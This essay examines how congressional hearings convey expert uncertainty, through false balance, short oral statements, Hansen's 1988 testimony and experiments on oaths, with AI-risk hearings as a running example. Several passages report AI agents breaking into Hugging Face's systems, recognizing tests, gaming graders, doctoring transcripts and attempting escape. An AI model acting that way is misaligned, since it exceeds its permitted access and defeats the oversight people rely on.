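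It also matters which hearings the dissenters attend. Nanko and Coan (2024), in *Defeating cap-and-trade*, found that witnesses who disputed mainstream climate science got access to the hearings where they could best block legislation. The number of their testimonies rose with the fossil fuel industry's lobbying, but this correlation does not show that lobbying got them invited.

*Where Does Political Polarization Come From?* (Fisher, Waggle and Leifeld, 2012) counts individual statements at 71 climate hearings from 2005 to 2008. The figures below cover everyone who made a formal statement, including members of Congress, but exclude the question rounds.

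| Claim | Statements disagreeing, 2005–06 | Statements disagreeing, 2007–08 |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change is real and human-caused | 22 of 98 (22%) | 19 of 169 (11%) |
| Greenhouse gases cause it | 12 of 64 (19%) | 4 of 110 (4%) |
| Regulating carbon dioxide will not hurt the economy | 52 of 81 (64%) | 36 of 86 (42%) |

Much of the growing consensus on the science that Fisher and colleagues see may come from a change in who spoke. Democrats took control of Congress between the two periods, and Republican members fell from 24% of speakers to 5%. Scientists made up only 8% of speakers in the first period and 11% in the second, so the figures describe debate in the hearings better than expert opinion.

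They also show that disagreement can vary widely between claims on one subject. Committees often ask the same panel about both economic costs and greenhouse gases, but in 2007–08 a panel split two to two would have matched the debate over costs fairly well and badly misrepresented the debate over greenhouse gases.

One careful witness may convey disagreement better than two opposed ones, but counting statements for and against a claim can misrepresent that witness. Fisher and colleagues recorded Ralph Cicerone, then head of the National Academy of Sciences, as speaking on both sides of whether climate change is real and human-caused. They interpret mixed statements like his as attempts to align with both camps, but a scientist who explained the evidence and then its limits could have produced the same record.

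A hearing can also look more or less divided without any change in expert opinion. Leifeld and Fisher (2025), in *Up and Down With… Polarisation?*, studied 1,150 testimonies from 2013 to early 2017 and found that polarization rose and fell with domestic political events, while outside events such as extreme weather made little difference.

### What two opposing experts do to an audience

According to the *Consensus Handbook* (2024), people think on average that about 67% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming, when the true figure is about 97%. Many things could cause that gap. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested whether two opposing comments distort people's impressions even when they are shown the exact split among experts.

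In one experiment, 393 Americans each saw how a panel of leading economists had voted on one of four statements. The economists largely agreed on two of them. For example, 93% thought a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than rules such as fuel economy standards, and only 2% disagreed. They were divided on the other two, such as whether a higher minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs (38% to 36%, with the rest uncertain). Some participants saw only the percentages. Others also read a short comment from one economist on each side.

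When the economists largely agreed, participants who read the two comments on the same screen as the vote percentages thought there was much less agreement than participants who saw only the percentages. Those who read the comments were also less likely to think there was enough agreement to guide government policy. When the economists were divided, the comments made little difference.

The effect was modest, accounting for about 3% of the variation in perceived agreement. Koehler also asked people to predict how many of twenty more economists would agree with the statement, and the effect on those predictions was not statistically significant. The comments may have changed how people felt about the 93% more than how they remembered it. If so, a senator might quote the split correctly and still treat the question as open.

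The order of the comments affected one measure. On a five-point scale, participants rated the agreement as a basis for policy at 3.25 when the supporter's comment came first and 2.87 when the opponent's did. Committees choose the order of witnesses, so they may be able to produce a similar effect.

These participants were paid 25 cents for a few minutes online, and lawmakers might react differently. Koehler's experiments with film reviews suggest that the effect could be stronger at a hearing. The effect was nearly twice as large when participants had to rate each review excerpt, which forced them to pay attention to it. Members of Congress may listen to opposing witnesses for two hours and hear the true split among experts in one sentence. But Koehler notes that people with firm opinions may find it easier to dismiss an expert they disagree with, and many lawmakers have firm opinions.

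Northwestern University's *The dangers of balanced climate change reporting* describes research in which people gave less weight to climate change deniers after reading a statement that emphasized the broader expert consensus. Together with Koehler's results, this research suggests that a chair who announces the split among experts will reduce the distortion but probably not remove it.

### Is AI a similar case?

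The record of climate hearings is a good guide to AI hearings only on questions where AI experts largely agree, and they do not largely agree about catastrophic risk. In late 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction. A four-person panel that matched these answers would have about two witnesses at 10% or more and two below it, so the even split that misleads people about greenhouse gases would be roughly accurate here.

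The survey is three years old, and opinion may have shifted a lot since. It is also unclear whose opinion a panel should represent. People who publish AI research know how the systems work but may be no better than others at predicting how society will use them. AI safety specialists have thought more about the danger, but many chose the field because they were already worried.

Dividing experts into two camps also loses most of what they know when their views are probabilities. In the earlier hypothetical, an engineer's twelve specialists put the risk to a city's water at between 2% and 30%. Suppose their estimates were 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8, 10, 10, 12, 14, 15 and 30%, which average 10%. A committee that wanted a lively debate would invite the specialists at 2% and 30%. A senator who averaged the two would settle on 16%, which is higher than eleven of the twelve estimates.

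The committee could choose a more representative panel by dividing the list into four groups of three and inviting the middle person from each, whose estimates would be 3%, 7%, 10% and 15%. Members would then see that most specialists consider the risk real but unlikely. They would not hear from the specialist at 30%, who might be wrong or might have noticed something the others missed. If the risk is severe, the chance that the others missed something is a good reason to hear an outlier, as long as someone tells the committee that this person's view is unusual.

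False balance is still possible in AI hearings. OpenAI's agents did break into Hugging Face's systems, so a panel evenly split on whether this happened would mislead the committee. A split panel could be fair if the question were whether the break-in makes a catastrophe more likely.

### Should opposing experts confront each other?

The case for adversarial panels is that experts can find weaknesses in each other's claims that committee members would miss. Committees often use panels for witnesses with differing views, and the Congressional Research Service notes that some observers think this stimulates debate and draws out more relevant information. A committee can also order the witnesses so that one responds to another. If an engineer estimates a risk at 10% but forgets to add that this assumes current trends hold, a rival has an incentive to point out the omission, while witnesses who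 agree with her might let it pass.

Kornberg's interviews offer some evidence that opposing testimony can change how a member thinks, though not that the expert who changed the member's thinking was right. A senior Democratic lawmaker described hearing one of the majority's experts and thinking, "I hadn't thought about that, that makes a lot of sense."

Three House hearings in 1995 illustrate the case against. Dana Rohrabacher, a California Republican, called them to examine claims that politics had distorted the science on ozone depletion, global warming and dioxins. McCright and Dunlap recount that at the first hearing, Representative Lynn Rivers asked Representative John Doolittle which peer-reviewed work had led him to doubt the science of ozone depletion. Doolittle cited Fred Singer, a witness that day and one of the five climate skeptics. When Rivers objected that Singer did not publish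 in peer-reviewed journals, Doolittle replied, "I'm not going to get involved in a mumbo-jumbo of peer-reviewed documents."

George Brown, a Democratic congressman, later complained that skeptics at these hearings seemed more credible because they contradicted the peer-reviewed consensus. He was a political opponent of the people who ran the hearings, so his account is not neutral. But it fits the exchange over Singer, in which Rivers raised an objection that anyone could have checked and Doolittle rejected peer review as a test.

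Confrontation is most useful when listeners can recognize a flaw once someone points it out, such as a missing condition or an arithmetic error. They usually can't settle a dispute over how to interpret a climate model or a safety test of an AI system, and may conclude only that the experts disagree. Before such an argument starts, the chair could ask each witness how many of their colleagues share their view. Koehler gave participants this information in exact percentages, but the opposing comments still swayed them somewhat.

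## What is lost when written testimony becomes a five-minute statement?

A witness usually has about five minutes to tell a committee everything she wants to say, though her written testimony can be much longer. Even a single sentence on how many experts share a view takes some of that time. Any probability, condition or source she leaves out of the spoken version will reach only the people who read the written one.

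### The rules on time

House Rule XI, as the Congressional Research Service describes it, directs committees to collect written statements in advance "to the greatest extent practicable" and to limit witnesses to "brief summaries" of them. The five minutes in the rule are for members' questions, not witnesses' statements. Committees decide how long witnesses may speak, and the chair's invitation letter may state the limit. The House also wants written statements online 24 hours before the witness appears, if practicable, and no later than a day afterwards. Some House committees may exclude a witness who doesn't submit one.

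Senate Rule XXVI sets a one-day deadline for written statements, which the chair and the senior minority member can agree to waive (U.S. Senate, *United States Senate Manual, 116th Congress*). Committees usually set deadlines of 24 to 72 hours, and some also ask for a brief summary. The Congressional Research Service (2007) explained that many committees limit oral testimony partly because the written version is usually available beforehand. Limiting oral testimony for this reason makes sense only if someone reads the written version.

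The written testimony may itself be rushed. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company received its invitation to Hawley's Wednesday hearing on the Friday before, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). Under the one-day rule, Sam Altman's statement would have been due on Tuesday, which left a weekend and two working days to write it.

In the House, the written statement also includes information about the witness. People who testify in a nongovernmental capacity must attach a curriculum vitae and disclose related federal grants and payments from foreign governments over the past 36 months. They must also say whether they serve as a director, officer or adviser of an organization with an interest in the subject. A member who only listens to the oral statement may miss all of this. The required disclosures don't include research grants from private companies,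 so even the written statement might not show that a professor has industry funding.

Questioning takes far more time than the statements. If a committee has 20 members and each uses one five-minute turn, questioning five witnesses lasts 100 minutes, or 20 minutes per witness. If members talk for half of that time, each witness has ten minutes for answers, split into short pieces on topics the members chose. Including the five-minute statement, each witness speaks for 15 minutes at a hearing that lasts over two hours.

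Read literally, the House rule lets each member question each witness for five minutes. With 20 members and five witnesses, that would take 500 minutes, more than eight hours. Committees usually give each member one five-minute turn for the whole panel instead, which takes 100 minutes. If each witness's statement ran 15 minutes instead of five and the hearing stayed the same length, the time for questions would fall to 50 minutes.

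### What Kokotajlo fitted into five minutes

Daniel Kokotajlo submitted full written testimony to Hawley's subcommittee and separately published his five-minute talk, which is about 940 words long. To finish in time, he would have had to speak at almost 190 words a minute, which is fast. At that pace, a 5,000-word written statement would take about 27 minutes to read aloud, so a witness would have to cut about four-fifths of it to fit in five minutes.

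Lack of time is a poor reason to leave a probability out of a five-minute statement. Kokotajlo's forecast that companies had about a 50% chance of automating AI research by the end of 2028 took 11 words, or roughly three and a half seconds. He spent 32 words, or about ten seconds, comparing the outside investigation of OpenAI's rogue agents to a visit to Jurassic Park on which the investigator may ask about only one of the dinosaur escapes. That was probably a good use of the time, since senators may well remember the comparison.

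Of his main risk claims, he gave a probability only for the forecast. The table lists the claims in the order he made them.

| Claim in the talk | Stated confidence | Condition or period | Support given aloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies will automate AI research | "About 50%" | By the end of 2028 | AI already writes almost all the code at such companies |
| They will have swarms of agents hundreds of times larger | "They'll have" | If they automate AI research | The size of the swarm that attacked Hugging Face |
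| People will notice AI misbehavior too late | "May" | If much more capable AI systems misbehave in this way within a year or two | The Hugging Face break-in |
| An AI system's behavior in tests will give almost no evidence of its behavior in new situations | "Will" | "Soon" | AI systems increasingly recognize when someone is testing them |
| AI systems will cover up their misbehavior and succeed | "Might" | None | Earlier attempts to fool grading systems and doctor transcripts |
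| Automating AI research will end badly | "This is a recipe for disaster" | If companies do it | The claims above |

The spoken version kept most of the conditions in the written testimony. Kokotajlo, for example, said that putting AI in charge of making more AI would be a recipe for disaster, rather than predicting disaster outright. He defined superintelligence as AI that is better than the best humans at everything and also faster and cheaper. But he did not define "alignment", which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend, or "chain of thought", the text in which a model works through a problem. A senator who didn't know these terms would have had trouble following much of the argument.

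The spoken statement kept less of his sourcing. He named Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, and quoted him twice, which took almost 60 words. For the claim that OpenAI and Anthropic each spend around half of their computing power on AI research and development, he cited only "recent estimates". He said that the agents in the break-in had "reasonable-looking scores" on safety tests, but he didn't name the tests or give the scores. A listener who doubted either claim would have had to look elsewhere for the evidence.

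The talk also left out the reasoning behind the 50%. Kokotajlo said that he and his team thought automation could happen "any year now", but not how far their estimates differed or what evidence would change his mind. He also didn't say exactly what would make the forecast true. He described AI doing "the whole research process, not just the coding", but if AI runs nearly every experiment at the end of 2028 and people still choose which ones to run, reasonable people could disagree about whether the forecast came true. Settling such questions takes paragraphs, so a five-minute limit leaves no room for most of them.

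Because only one of the six claims came with a probability, a senator could also easily attach it to the wrong claim and remember "a 50% chance of disaster." The 50% is the chance that companies automate AI research by a certain date. The chance of a disaster by that route also depends on how likely disaster is if they do, which Kokotajlo did not say in the talk. If that likelihood is 10%, the overall chance is 5%, and if it is 80%, the overall chance is 40%.

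### Witnesses who chose other words

Marius Hobbhahn, who sat on the same panel and has a similar outlook, made nearly the same forecast without giving a probability. According to Liu, he said that leading AI companies could develop fully automated AI researchers within two years, while Kokotajlo's date was 27 months away. Senators learned much less about how likely Hobbhahn thought this was, because he said only that it "could" happen. Both men testified in the same format, which suggests that the difference came from the witness rather than the time limit.

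*On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (Hobbhahn, 2026), a written account published on the day of the hearing, gives figures for how fast AI research was changing. On a task of speeding up the code for training a small model, Anthropic's Claude achieved a threefold speedup in May 2025 and a 52-fold speedup in April 2026. Claude was also leading 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. The 26% figure includes a link to Anthropic's own page, so a reader can check what "leading" means there. Someone listening to the testimony can't do that, even if the witness reads out the same number.

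Kurt Gaudette of Dragos was less inclined to describe AI as a new kind of threat. He described a failed attack on the water utility in Monterrey, in which an AI system rapidly tried thousands of password combinations. This account suits a short statement because the attack had already happened, so he didn't need to estimate its probability. But a single case doesn't show how often such attacks will succeed. His claim that many small and midsize American utilities lack the staff and money to monitor their networks is more important for that question, though "many" doesn't specify how large the problem is.

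Jim Mitre of RAND, a research organization, testified in March 2025 about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI system that outperforms people. His testimony is a useful comparison because it concerned military advantage rather than AI companies losing control of their systems. He began his spoken statement (Mitre, 2025, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*) by asking what the government would do if a company announced a model that could do the work of a million excellent programmers. He said this "could" seriously disrupt the balance between attack and defense in cyberspace. In his written testimony, he said that AGI "might" give a large advantage to whoever had it first, through the sudden emergence of a decisive "wonder weapon".

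Neither the written passage nor the spoken one gives a probability, so the spoken version did not omit one. Mitre was asking senators to plan for a possibility. A government may sensibly prepare for something without agreeing on how likely it is, but it would need at least a rough estimate to decide how much to spend.

Having the longer written text did not stop a reporter from dropping the hedge in part of an article. The Washington Times (2025) quoted Mitre's sentence with "might" in it, but the article's opening said RAND had warned lawmakers that they needed to prepare for "the sudden emergence" of such weapons, with no sign of doubt that they would emerge.

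These four witnesses are too few to support a general rule, but in their cases the time limit seems to have made methods and sources more likely to be cut than hedges. Saying "could" or "might" takes almost no time, and even a percentage takes only a few seconds.

### James Hansen and the 99%

On June 23, 1988, James Hansen, director of NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, told the Senate energy committee that global warming had begun. *Greenhouse Effect and Global Climate Change* (Hansen, 1988) presented three separate conclusions. The first was that the earth was warmer than at any time since measurements began. The second was that the warming was large enough to attribute to the greenhouse effect "with a high degree of confidence". The third, based on computer simulations, was that the greenhouse effect was already large enough to begin changing the odds of extreme events such as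 heat waves (quoted in part in Common Dreams, 2018).

Hansen's famous 99% confidence was in the claim that the warming was a real trend. He compared the recent rise in temperature with normal year-to-year variation and put the chance of so large a rise happening by accident at about 1%. This calculation doesn't identify the cause, since a brighter sun could also produce a real trend. Hansen argued separately that the greenhouse effect was responsible, based on whether the size and pattern of the warming fitted what theory predicted.

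The Associated Press reported at the time that Hansen had said there was only a 1% chance that he was wrong to blame rising temperatures on the greenhouse effect. But that figure applied to his claim that the warming was not an accident. For the claim that the greenhouse effect was the cause, he had expressed "a high degree of confidence". That could mean 90%, which would make the chance of being wrong 10%, ten times what the AP reported.

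The same report began by saying that the drought and heat wave then affecting much of the United States couldn't be blamed on the greenhouse effect, although similar ones would become much more common. Another 1988 news report, which the free-market energy blog MasterResource later reprinted, also included the scientists' caution about attribution. Reporters on a deadline thus distinguished a general trend from a particular drought, which is probably the distinction that mattered most to their readers that summer.

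Twenty years later, Craig (2008) wrote in Columbia University's magazine that Hansen had been "99 percent certain" that pollution was already warming the earth and causing droughts and heat waves. The figure now covered the warming trend, its cause and its effects on the weather, with no distinction between them. Craig also wrote that Hansen wanted lawmakers to "stop waffling" and deal with the problem. In the 1988 report, Hansen said it was time to stop waffling and say that the evidence was "pretty strong". He was commenting on how people described the evidence, and "pretty strong" is much weaker than 99%.

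A five-minute limit can't be blamed for an article written in 2008. But Hansen's case suggests that when a witness gives a precise figure for one claim and states the others only in words, people are likely to apply the figure to the others too. Kokotajlo's 50% could be misread in the same way. Giving a rough number for each important claim would make this mistake less likely, but it takes more time, and an expert may not have a number she trusts for every claim.

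### When someone else edits the written version

In 1989, Hansen's spoken answers were a more reliable guide to his views than his written testimony. He testified again on May 8, before a Senate subcommittee chaired by Al Gore. As a federal employee, he had to submit his written testimony for government review first. The White House budget office changed it, so that his projections of drought and storms read as estimates from models still under development rather than reliable predictions. When Gore questioned him, Hansen said the added text did not reflect his views.

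The change resembles the hedges careful scientists use, but a hedge helps calibration only if it matches what the expert believes. If a scientist thinks an outcome is 90% likely, testimony that implies 50% misrepresents her as badly as testimony that implies certainty. Anyone who read only the written statement in 1989 would have learned how confident the budget office wanted Hansen to sound, not how confident he was.

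The form of the hearing helped Hansen in two ways. First, he could separate his views from his employer's in his own words, and Hansen (1989), in *Climate Surprises*, opened by saying that his opinions represented his group's "scientific conclusions, not necessarily NASA policy". Second, the question round let Senator Gore ask about particular passages in public. Neither would have helped much if Gore had not known or cared about the changes to Hansen's testimony.

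Federal officials are the largest group of witnesses in Congress, so this review could affect a lot of testimony. It is hard to know how often review changes a risk claim, because the witness has a strong reason to keep quiet about the change. Review can also remove real errors. A university professor or the head of a nonprofit does not need the White House's approval, so outside witnesses have one advantage unrelated to their knowledge.

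### Who reads the full text?

Direct evidence on who reads written testimony is scarce, but the most likely readers are the committee aides who summarize it. If the committee asks for a digest, the Senate rule requires them to prepare one before the hearing, and the Congressional Research Service notes that they sometimes also give such summaries to the press and the public. Among senators and their staff, an aide may be the only person who reads the whole document.

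If members rely on aides to read the written testimony, it often reaches them as a second summary, and the expert doesn't choose what goes into this one. An aide with five statements to condense might write "witness warns of AI attacks on water systems" and leave out more than the five-minute talk did. But a good aide could bring back a condition that the witness had no time to mention by turning it into a question. The outcome depends on how much the aide knows about the subject and what the chair wants from the hearing.

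After the hearing, the committee can ask staff for another summary, this one of the spoken testimony. Under the Senate rule, the chair and the senior minority member must approve the summary before it goes into the printed record, but the witness does not have to approve it.

Written testimony may matter more when few members attend. The printed record of Mitre's hearing, the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence Cyber Capabilities* (2025), shows only two senators present. The other members of the subcommittee would have had to watch a recording, read the testimony or rely on someone who had. Reporters also read written testimony, as the quotation from Mitre's statement shows. But in her report on Hawley's hearing, Liu quoted Kokotajlo's spoken line about "AIs in charge of making the AIs that make the AIs", which is much easier to remember than a date and a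 percentage.

### The case for short statements

A short time limit makes witnesses decide what matters most, and their choices are informative. Kokotajlo used nearly a quarter of his talk to recommend more transparency from AI companies and less use of computing power to automate research. A longer talk might have explained his forecast better, but senators can't vote on a forecast. Some legislators will reasonably prefer to hear what an expert wants them to do and leave the methods to their staff.

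Short statements also leave time for more witnesses, who together can convey some of the uncertainty that each one leaves out. In the earlier example, four specialists put the risk to a city's water at 3%, 7%, 10% and 15%. If each speaks for five minutes, the committee hears all four estimates directly. If one of them speaks for twenty minutes, the committee hears a fuller argument for a single estimate and must trust that person to describe the others fairly. The longer explanation might be more useful for a claim that most experts accept, but the four short talks are probably better for a disputed probability.

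The time saved on statements can also go to discussion. At *What's the Big Idea?*, a July 2022 hearing of the House Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress, the chair asked five witnesses to speak for only about three minutes each because the panel was larger than usual. The committee then allowed up to 30 minutes of extended questioning per witness. A member would have had time to ask what an estimate assumed and to follow up on the answer. The three-minute limit was apparently not strict. The first witness, the political scientist Lee Drutman, spoke about 770 words, which would take just over four minutes at Kokotajlo's pace.

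This defense is weaker where members have only five minutes each, because they may never ask the follow-up question. It also depends on witnesses dropping what matters least, but a witness trying to persuade a committee has a reason to drop whatever makes her claim sound less certain, and she can plausibly blame the time limit. At Kokotajlo's pace, the engineer with the 10% estimate would have needed only about four more seconds to include the condition and range she left out.

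## Does testifying under oath make expert claims more accurate?

Limited speaking time can excuse a witness for leaving out her doubts, but not for saying something she knows is false. Criminal law exists partly to deter such lies, and the oath is its best-known tool for doing so. An oath could well make witnesses more honest, but many wrong forecasts come from people who believe them, and more honesty would not correct those.

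### What the law punishes

Perjury law applies only to sworn witnesses. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026), a witness commits perjury only by willfully giving false testimony on a material matter before a "competent tribunal". A committee is competent only if it has a quorum when the witness makes the false statement, which means two members in the House and one on almost all Senate committees. In 1975 a federal appeals court reversed a perjury conviction because a Senate committee had never published its rule that one senator was enough for a quorum.

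Most statements to committees are unsworn, but a separate law on false statements covers many of them. It applies to "any investigation or review" that a committee conducts under its chamber's rules, and the penalty is a fine of up to $250,000, up to five years in prison, or both. The Congressional Research Service thinks the law extends to interviews with committee staff, and it probably covers written testimony too, since the quoted wording isn't limited to speech. It may not cover a hearing held only to discuss a bill, which may be neither an investigation nor a review. A third law forbids "corruptly" obstructing a congressional inquiry, which can include making a misleading statement or withholding information.

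The maximum prison term for perjury is five years, the same as under the false-statements law, so swearing in a witness adds little to the punishment she could face where that law already applies. Any extra effect would have to come mostly from the act of swearing. Committees can't prosecute a suspected lie themselves, but they can refer it to the Justice Department, which decides whether to pursue it.

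Each committee has its own rules on when to swear in witnesses. The House Agriculture Committee, like many others, leaves the choice to the chair. The Senate Aging Committee swears in everyone who testifies "to matters of fact" unless it waives the oath, so on a strict reading an expert giving only a forecast would not have to take it. Committees swear in witnesses more often at investigative hearings than at legislative ones.

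The House also tries to expose conflicts of interest, whether or not a witness takes an oath. Its "Truth in Testimony" rule requires nongovernmental witnesses to attach disclosures to their written testimony. The false-statements law also covers documents that a rule requires people to submit to Congress, so lying in a disclosure could be a crime. Members can learn from an honest disclosure why a witness might want them to believe a claim, but they still have to judge the claim itself.

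### Three sentences under oath

Suppose the engineer from the earlier example now works for an AI company, and a committee swears her in. She makes three claims about the company's AI agents and the risk of attacks.

| Her sentence | Possible crime | Honest mistake |
|---|---|---|
| "None of our agents left the test network in July." | She knew that one had | She relied on a faulty log |
| "I put the chance that one could get out today at 1%." | Her real estimate was 10% | She believed 1%, but the evidence supported 10% |
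| "No AI-directed attack will cut off a large city's water before 2031." | She thought such an attack was likely | She believed it, and an attack happens in 2029 |

The first sentence is the easiest to check, because the company has records of what its agents did. Prosecutors would still have to show that she knew what the records contained.

The second sentence states her own opinion. The perjury statute punishes a witness for stating what she "does not believe to be true", so she could be lying about her estimate even if 1% later proves to be the better figure. To prove she lied, prosecutors would need something like an email in which she told a colleague 10%.

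The third sentence is the most confident and carries the least legal risk for her. Nobody in 2026 can know that it is false, so she could lie only about what she expects. If she sincerely gives ten forecasts a 90% chance each and only five come true, she was badly overconfident but did not break the law.

### Do oaths reduce lying?

Experiments suggest that oaths make claims more accurate, though usually not by much. The largest, *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2025), tested 21 oaths on 21,506 people in Britain and the United States. Participants earned money by sorting numbers online and then reported their income, which the researchers taxed at 35%. The tax went to the Red Cross, and there was no penalty for underreporting.

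According to the study's preprint, *I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good* (2024), the oaths together shifted honesty by d = 0.09, or about a tenth of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much people differ. Ten of the 21 oaths made a statistically significant difference on their own. The table shows the key words of four of the 21 oaths.

| Oath | Share of income reported | Participants who underreported |
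|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% | 31.3% |
| "To earn the trust of my fellow citizens" | 82.7% | 28.8% |
| "I hereby swear upon my honor" | 84.5% | 28.1% |
| "I understand that misreporting is forbidden" | 89.4% | 21.5% |
| "Honest information when reporting my final income from the sorting task" | 89.7% | 18.5% |

Of the 21 oaths tested, the one on the participant's honor sounds the most like one a committee would use, and only two did worse. The best oath named the exact statement that had to be honest, which is much more specific than a promise to tell "the truth, the whole truth, and nothing but the truth." If the result carries over to hearings, a chair might do better to ask an expert to affirm that the probabilities she gives are the ones she believes. The gain would probably be modest, since even the best oath had an effect of only d = 0.17 after Zickfeld and colleagues corrected for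 having selected it from 21.

Earlier research looked more favorable. Zickfeld and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 124 effects that averaged d = 0.27, but the average falls to as little as 0.14 after correction for journals' preference for positive results. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* found an average effect of 0.13 across several studies, though in one of them the oath made people more dishonest.

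Oaths seem to work better when people recognize that they are about to lie. In *Truth-telling under Oath* (Jacquemet, Luchini and colleagues, 2019), 240 people each saw a die roll and sent another player a message about it, four times, with different payoffs for a false message. When the instructions called a false message a lie, an oath reduced false messages from 25.4% to 17.1%. When the instructions used neutral words, the drop from 34.2% to 30.4% was not significant.

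Among people who lied under the neutral instructions, those who had signed the oath did take longer to decide, with a median of 37 seconds instead of 31. Jacquemet and colleagues take this as a sign that the signers knew they were lying but felt the situation allowed it. An executive who sees an optimistic risk estimate as ordinary public relations may feel the same way.

Some people also respond to oaths much more than others. *Who'll stop lying under oath?* (Jacquemet, Luchini and colleagues, 2019) found fewer partial liars under oath in a tax game, but no change in the number of chronic liars. In *Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?*, an oath curbed lies that hurt the other player but had little or no effect on lies that benefited both. An oath may therefore do little to stop a scientist from exaggerating a danger to get lawmakers to act, or an executive from playing one down to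 prevent a panic, if they sincerely think that everyone gains. But the evidence is mixed. In the die game with explicit wording, the oath cut mutually beneficial lies from 60% to 36.7%.

### Do oaths make people more careful?

The accuracy of a forecast probably depends more on the expert's care than on her honesty. To be well calibrated, she has to look up how often similar events have happened, check her assumptions and ask what her colleagues think. *Do truth-telling oaths improve honesty in crowd-working?* (Jacquemet, James and colleagues, 2021) comes closest to separating this kind of effort from honesty.

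Researchers asked 1,366 online workers to flip a coin ten times and paid them 10 cents for each head they reported. Honest flipping would produce ten heads about once in a thousand tries, but 17.8% of workers who had not taken an oath claimed ten, compared with 12.9% of those who had. Many workers also answered in less than 30 seconds, too fast to have flipped a coin ten times. Their share was 42% without the oath and 40% with it, which was not a significant difference. The oath therefore reduced the most extreme lies without getting many more people to do the task. Sworn workers spent almost 30 seconds longer on the whole survey, so they may have taken a little more care elsewhere.

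In the experiment most like real testimony, participants watched a video and answered questions about it, with payments that rewarded deception. Jacquemet, Launay and colleagues reported in *Does the oath enhance truth-telling in eyewitness testimony?* (April 2026) that an oath reduced deception by 39.2% (95% confidence interval 20.1% to 59.5%). The oath did not impair the performance of participants who told the truth, but the abstract doesn't mention any improvement, which would have suggested that the oath increases accuracy as well as honesty.

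None of these studies used expert witnesses. The participants knew the true answer or could have found it by flipping a coin, while an engineer estimating the chance of an attack has no true answer to conceal. Participants also answered alone and on the spot, whereas a witness in Congress has usually prepared a text, perhaps with lawyers, and has a professional reputation to protect. If concern for her reputation already keeps her honest, an oath would add less. But the experimental oaths carried no threat of prison, so a real one might have more effect.

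In *Commitment to the truth creates trust in market exchange*, Jacquemet, Luchini and colleagues (2024) found that an oath worked about as well in a trust game as a mild fine for deception, while a fine large enough to deter deception produced the most cooperation. This suggests that a committee worried about lies would gain more from a credible threat of prosecution than from the ceremony of an oath.

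An oath can also affect the listener. In *Coordination with Communication under Oath* (Jacquemet, Luchini and colleagues, 2015), when all players swore to tell the truth before a coordination game, senders were more truthful and receivers trusted their messages more. The extra trust made sense in the game because the messages had improved, but it could mislead a committee whose witness is sincere and overconfident. Suppose such a witness estimates a risk at 50% when the best estimate is 20%, and a senator who suspects exaggeration treats it as 30%. If the oath persuades the senator to accept the 50%, his error grows from 10 percentage points to 30.

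### Does legal exposure make company witnesses vaguer?

A witness who fears prosecution can protect herself by telling the truth or by saying less. The claim "Our monitoring caught 99% of escape attempts in testing" is useful to a committee, but it is easy to disprove if the company's records show 80%. A company lawyer reviewing the testimony would have good reason to prefer "We have strong safeguards," which is almost impossible to disprove but contains no technical risk claim.

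Perjury law partly protects answers that are true but evasive. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), a film producer under oath was asked whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He truthfully replied that his company had once had one, but did not mention that he had also had a personal account. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction, reasoning that the questioner should have followed up. A member of Congress with five minutes for questions may not have time to do so. The obstruction law also covers misleading statements, but prosecutors must show an improper purpose as well.

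It is hard to say how much the oath itself makes testimony vague, because companies have other legal reasons to be careful. The day before Hawley's hearing on rogue AI agents, the advocacy group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face, as Liu reported. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". Anything specific an OpenAI executive told the senators the next day could have helped the plaintiffs, whether or not the executive was under oath.

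Congress can remove part of this risk for a witness who refuses to answer on the ground that the truth would incriminate him. A committee can vote by a two-thirds majority to seek a court order that compels him to testify and bars prosecutors from using his testimony, or evidence derived from it, against him. He can still be prosecuted for perjury if he lies. The order also doesn't protect against civil suits, which are probably the bigger worry for a company.

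A committee can also question a witness privately in a deposition, a sworn interview that is usually transcribed. Committee lawyers can conduct it without any members present. The Congressional Research Service suggests that privacy may encourage candor and that members can use depositions to prepare for a public hearing. An engineer might be more willing to give a rough 10% estimate there than on television, and the lawyers would have time to ask how she reached it. But the public would not hear her answer unless the committee released it.

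### Spoken answers and written ones

Witnesses have more time to answer questions for the record than questions at the hearing. Perjury law would rarely apply to these written answers, because they are normally unsworn and are written weeks later without a quorum present, but the false-statements law still could.

The extra time witnesses have for written answers can make those answers more informative or less. Suppose a senator at a sworn hearing asks a company's engineer how likely it is that one of the company's agents could escape, and she says, "Very unlikely." In writing, she could correct this to "about 1%, with a range from 0.2% to 5%, based on tests of last month's model". Or the company's lawyers could replace it with a paragraph about the company's commitment to security. If the written answer is better, the reason is probably the extra time and help she had, rather than the absence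 of an oath.

Written questions are most useful for getting comparable answers. At Hawley's hearing, Kokotajlo and Hobbhahn made similar forecasts about automated AI research, but only Kokotajlo gave a probability. A senator could have sent both men the same question, one that defined "automated" and set a date, and asked for a probability and reasons. Their answers would have shown whether they disagreed about the risk or had just used different words. Anyone could later check the answers against what happened.

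### Invitations, subpoenas and Sam Altman

Neither an oath nor a written question helps when a witness doesn't come. According to Hawley, the committee invited Altman to the September 30 hearing and he declined. He broke no law, because an invitation, unlike a valid subpoena, creates no duty to attend.

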